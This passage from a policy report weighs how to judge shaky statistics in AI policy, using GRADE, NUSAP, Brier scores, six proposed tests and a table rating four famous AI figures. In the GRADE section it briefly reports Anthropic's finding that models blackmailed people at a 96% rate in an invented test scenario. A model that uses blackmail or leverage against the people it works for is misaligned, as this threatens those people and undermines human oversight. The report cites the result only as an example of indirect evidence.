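Some requests for correction have worked. The Maritime Administration took down a study of barge mileage after a consultant asked it to correct the study, remove it or provide supporting documents. The National Toxicology Program removed the summary of a draft report after a chemical company pointed out that a tested sample was contaminated. But GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2015) found that agencies did not make the requested correction in 59 of 87 cases from 2010 to 2014. Some of those 59 requests presumably deserved to fail, and agencies dealt with 15 of them through another process.

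In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on the same subject, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Under the order, science should be:

- reproducible
- transparent
- open about error and uncertainty
- collaborative and interdisciplinary
- sceptical of its own findings and assumptions
- designed so that its hypotheses can prove false
- subject to unbiased peer review
- accepting of negative results
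- free of conflicts of interest

Federal employees who communicate a model's results should mention the important assumptions behind them. An agency that followed this rule couldn't quote PwC's $15.7 trillion figure without stating its baseline.

Enforcement is weaker than the list suggests. In each agency a senior appointee, usually political, runs the process for handling violations. Agency heads decide whether the order applies to national and homeland security work, which probably includes many official figures on cyberattacks. The order also discourages "overly precautionary" assumptions without mentioning overly optimistic ones, so an official could find it easier to challenge a high estimate of a risk than a high estimate of growth. The Center for Open Science, which promotes several of the listed practices, said the order applies them in a counterproductive way.

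The day before Trump signed the order, his administration published the children's health report, which Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. described as using "gold-standard" science. Seven of its more than 500 sources didn't appear to exist, according to Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025). One was a study of adolescent anxiety, and its supposed first author, Katherine Keyes, was surprised to hear of it. NOTUS found that officials replaced all seven with other studies or news articles. Kennedy refused to reveal who had written the report, according to CBS News. Someone has to check that cited sources exist, which takes no scientific judgement.

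### GRADE and the certainty of medical evidence

Medicine has a more developed system, called GRADE, which an international group of researchers began working on in 2000. People who write treatment guidelines use it to rate the certainty of the evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if:

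- flaws in the studies probably biased the results
- the studies disagree with each other
- the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question
- there are too few data for a precise answer
- unfavourable results probably went unpublished

They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if any remaining bias would probably have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

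GRADE's third reason for lowering a rating, indirectness, applies to many AI figures. Anthropic measured its 96% blackmail rate carefully, but in an invented scenario, so the rate is very indirect evidence of how models behave in real offices. PwC's use of South Korean automation data for China has the same problem.

GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the advice. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for example when patients would otherwise die, but it should explain why. Panels may do this too readily. In 2014 Paul Alexander and colleagues found that more than half of the strong recommendations the World Health Organization had made using GRADE relied on evidence rated low or very low in certainty. Outsiders could see this from the ratings, although the ratings hadn't prevented it.

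For most AI policy, GRADE would do little to help officials judge which of two weak figures is better. Hardly any of the questions have been studied in randomised trials, so nearly all the evidence would start with a rating of low and stay there.

### NUSAP and a number's pedigree

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out NUSAP, a notation they designed for weak numbers, in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the range of likely error, the assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree records how people produced it. Analysts typically score the pedigree from 0 to 4 on questions such as how good the data are, how sound the method is, how closely the thing measured matches the thing of interest, and whether anyone has compared the result with independent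 data.

The British deepfake figure would look roughly like this:

- **Numeral:** 8
- **Unit:** million deepfakes shared in 2025, countries unspecified
- **Spread:** none published
- **Assessment:** unknown, and probably a projection
- **Pedigree:** 0 or 1 on every question, because the government has published no data, method or check

In 2005 Jeroen van der Sluijs, James Risbey and Ravetz applied NUSAP to Dutch estimates of solvent fumes from paint. Experts scored the pedigree of the inputs, and the researchers compared those scores with how much each input contributed to the uncertainty of the total. Inputs that are both weak and influential deserve the most attention. One such input in PwC's forecast would be the statistically weak link between technology and productivity that underlies the large gain for Chinese manufacturing and construction.

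The scores are themselves opinions, and experts who share a bias will probably bring it to the scoring. The notation is also long. People who quoted PwC often dropped the two words "up to", so they are unlikely to copy out five entries.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster's record can show how good their forecasts are. The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For yes-or-no questions it is usually calculated like this:

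Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an AI bill will pass this year, a 70% chance that a certain company will release a new model, and a 20% chance that a court will block a regulation. The bill passes, but the other two events don't happen.

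| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% | 0 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 20% | 0 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.18 |

That is a little better than always answering 50%. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the new model. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. Easy questions also produce good scores, so it is best to compare people who answered the same questions.

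The formula requires a probability and an outcome, and Europol's forecast about synthetic content in 2026 provides neither. An undated forecast, such as "AI will replace most lawyers", can never be proved wrong, because its supporters can always say it hasn't happened yet.

A forecast with a date and a precise number may still be impossible to check. PwC's $15.7 trillion is the difference between world output in 2030 with new AI and without it. Statisticians will measure actual output in 2030, but nobody will ever observe what it would have been without new AI. PwC could have made the forecast partly checkable by publishing its expectations for things people can observe before then, such as how many companies in each industry would be using AI by 2025.

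### Declining to give a number

Sometimes the best answer is that nobody knows. Mengesha and colleagues allow for this in their framework for tracking harm from AI. Analysts use direct measurements if they can, combine partial sources if they can't, and otherwise ask experts for a range. If the experts can't agree, or if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analysts abstain from giving an estimate. The team calls abstaining "a valid finding in its own right".

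The team declined to judge whether AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms were increasing. Besides Verizon's unreliable counts, it searched two databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on news reports. One had one matching incident in the first year and two in the second, and the other had three and then four. The team had no usable count of attacks either. It couldn't find a register of the firms, and estimated that there were 1,500 to 2,500 worldwide. It thought attacks and the use of AI in them had probably both increased, but it labelled the question "unclassifiable".

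This result is more useful to an official than a made-up percentage because it shows which data are missing. It also gives later writers no number to copy.

The team could have abstained more often. For example, it estimated that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought support on these subjects had tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the team concluded with "medium" confidence that chatbots were becoming safer per conversation. Most of this depends on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which the team extended to every chatbot. OpenAI had also measured its failure rates on "challenging" conversations, so applying them to all conversations about suicide and self-harm probably overstates the harm. The trend may be right, but the 2.4 million and 4 million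 could easily become mythical numbers if people repeat them without the method.

### Six tests and four uses

These systems have enough in common to suggest a short list of tests. The choice of tests and the way they are matched to uses are this report's own, and no regulator has adopted them.

1. Can a reader trace the figure to the document where it first appeared?
2. Does it come with a definition of what counts as a case, and a denominator if it is a share or a rate?
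3. Could a competent outsider repeat the calculation?
4. Can readers see who paid for the figure and who benefits from it?
5. Does it have a range that reflects doubts about the assumptions as well as random error?
6. Is there a date by which someone will check, update or withdraw it?

How strictly to apply these tests depends on what the figure is for. OMB follows the same principle in its guidelines: "The more important the information, the higher the quality standards".

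When a minister cites a figure in a speech to illustrate that a problem exists, the figure needs a known source, a definition and disclosure of any interest its producer had in the result. Its exact size matters little as long as nobody relies on that size.

**Setting priorities.** Police deciding which kind of fraud to investigate first also need ranges and similar definitions for the figures they compare. A rough figure is good enough if both ends of its range would give the same order of priorities.

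**Cost-benefit analysis.** The figure should pass all six tests, because any error in it carries through to the result.

A legal threshold, such as the amount of computing power above which a developer must register a model, is a choice, so it can't be true or false. The evidence for it should still pass all six tests. Companies and courts must also be able to measure the quantity it applies to and get the same result, and the law should include the date for reviewing the threshold.

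The table applies the tests to four well-known figures.

| Test | AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks | Eight million deepfakes in 2025 | $15.7 trillion from AI in 2030 | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Yes, a paper that MIT has withdrawn | No source given | Yes | Yes |
| Definition and denominator | No. "AI-driven" is vague, and the total covers ten selected groups | No. Neither the types of media counted in 2023 nor the countries are clear | Mostly. It is a gain over a stated baseline | Yes in the survey, but campaigners widened the outcome and the group |
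| Calculation | The arithmetic, but not the labelling of groups as AI users | No | Partly. The method is public, but changing it requires PwC's model | The tally is simple, but nobody knows how respondents chose their answers |
| Interest | Partly. The paper names Safe Security staff but not the funding or board seats | No. The probable vendor source is missing | Yes. PwC offers AI advice in the report | Partly. The organiser is clear, but respondents' interests are not |
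| Range | None | None | Too narrow. The tests mostly vary timing | Answers vary widely, and 83% of those invited didn't respond |
| Review | An update promised in 2025 had not appeared by May 2026 | None | None for this figure, though PwC made a new forecast in 2025 | Repeated in 2023 with different wording |
| Suitable use | None | None until the government publishes a source | Illustration of one scenario | Setting research priorities, but not as a measured probability |

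Adding up the tests a figure passes would be a mistake. The ransomware figure does better than the deepfake figure only because its producers published enough for critics to show what was wrong with it. One failure can also be enough to rule a figure out. Adding a range and a review date to the 80% wouldn't help while its denominator covers only ten selected groups.

Narrowing a claim can sometimes make a figure usable. "Half of the 162 researchers who answered this question in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from losing control of AI" is clumsy, but it is accurate and anyone can look it up. Rewording can't make the deepfake figure usable until somebody finds its source.

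### Whether quality rules obstruct regulation

Industry has used rules like these to fight regulation. According to Scientific American's *A Regulation on Regulations*, the Information Quality Act was the work of the lobbyist Jim Tozzi. Environmental groups expected companies to use it to overwhelm agencies with challenges. In testimony on the act, Shapiro (2005) listed several abuses. One was using it to block action because information was incomplete, though the act was meant to address poor-quality information. Incomplete information is normal in both environmental and AI policy.

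A complaint about the quality of information helped remove a reason for regulating the weedkiller atrazine. Tozzi worked with Syngenta, atrazine's main manufacturer, on a petition to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency responded that hormone disruption could not be a "legitimate regulatory endpoint at this time", according to an article on the website of Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness.

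The act drew far fewer challenges than expected. Agencies received 24,618 requests in the first year, but 24,433 were about flood insurance maps, and Copeland reports that the act had prompted only about 35 substantive ones. Tozzi argued that petitions were difficult to file and that agencies could turn them down. The Center for Progressive Reform quotes a 2006 appeals court ruling that the act "creates no legal rights in any third parties", which meant companies couldn't use it to sue.

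This is only partly reassuring. OMB saw no evidence that the act had slowed rulemaking, but it was relying on its own impressions. GAO found that nobody could determine how the act affected agencies, because neither the agencies nor OMB had a way to track it. A single petition can also matter a lot, and no count includes the reports that agencies decided not to publish for fear of a challenge.

The six tests would be open to the same abuse if one bad figure could stop a policy, so they should apply only to the figure. An official whose number fails should drop it, narrow the claim or admit that the number is unknown, but needn't drop the policy. Opponents' figures should have to pass the same tests.

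### Whether they favour the well-funded

Businesses, trade groups and other profit-oriented organisations made more than half of the 80 substantive requests that GAO counted in the act's first two years. Private citizens made only 16 of the 87 requests from 2010 to 2014. Large companies can also pay economists to build a model, document every step and calculate a range, while a charity that helps victims of deepfakes may have only its case files.

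Most of the six tests take little money or skill. Anyone can name a source, define a term, disclose who paid and set a review date, yet the table shows that a famous university, a huge consultancy and a national government each failed at least one of these. A charity that reports how many people contacted it about fake nudes last year, and explains how it counted them, would do better than any of the three. Outsiders can also use quality rules, as Full Fact did against the Home Office. Repeating calculations and estimating ranges take more money and skill, so when an important decision depends on a small group's figure, the government's own analysts should do that work.

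The tests apply only to figures that someone has produced. Companies can afford to measure the costs of a proposed rule, while the people it would protect may not know about one another. An official who has three well-documented estimates of the costs and none of the harm should record the harm as unknown, because leaving it out of the calculation treats it as zero.
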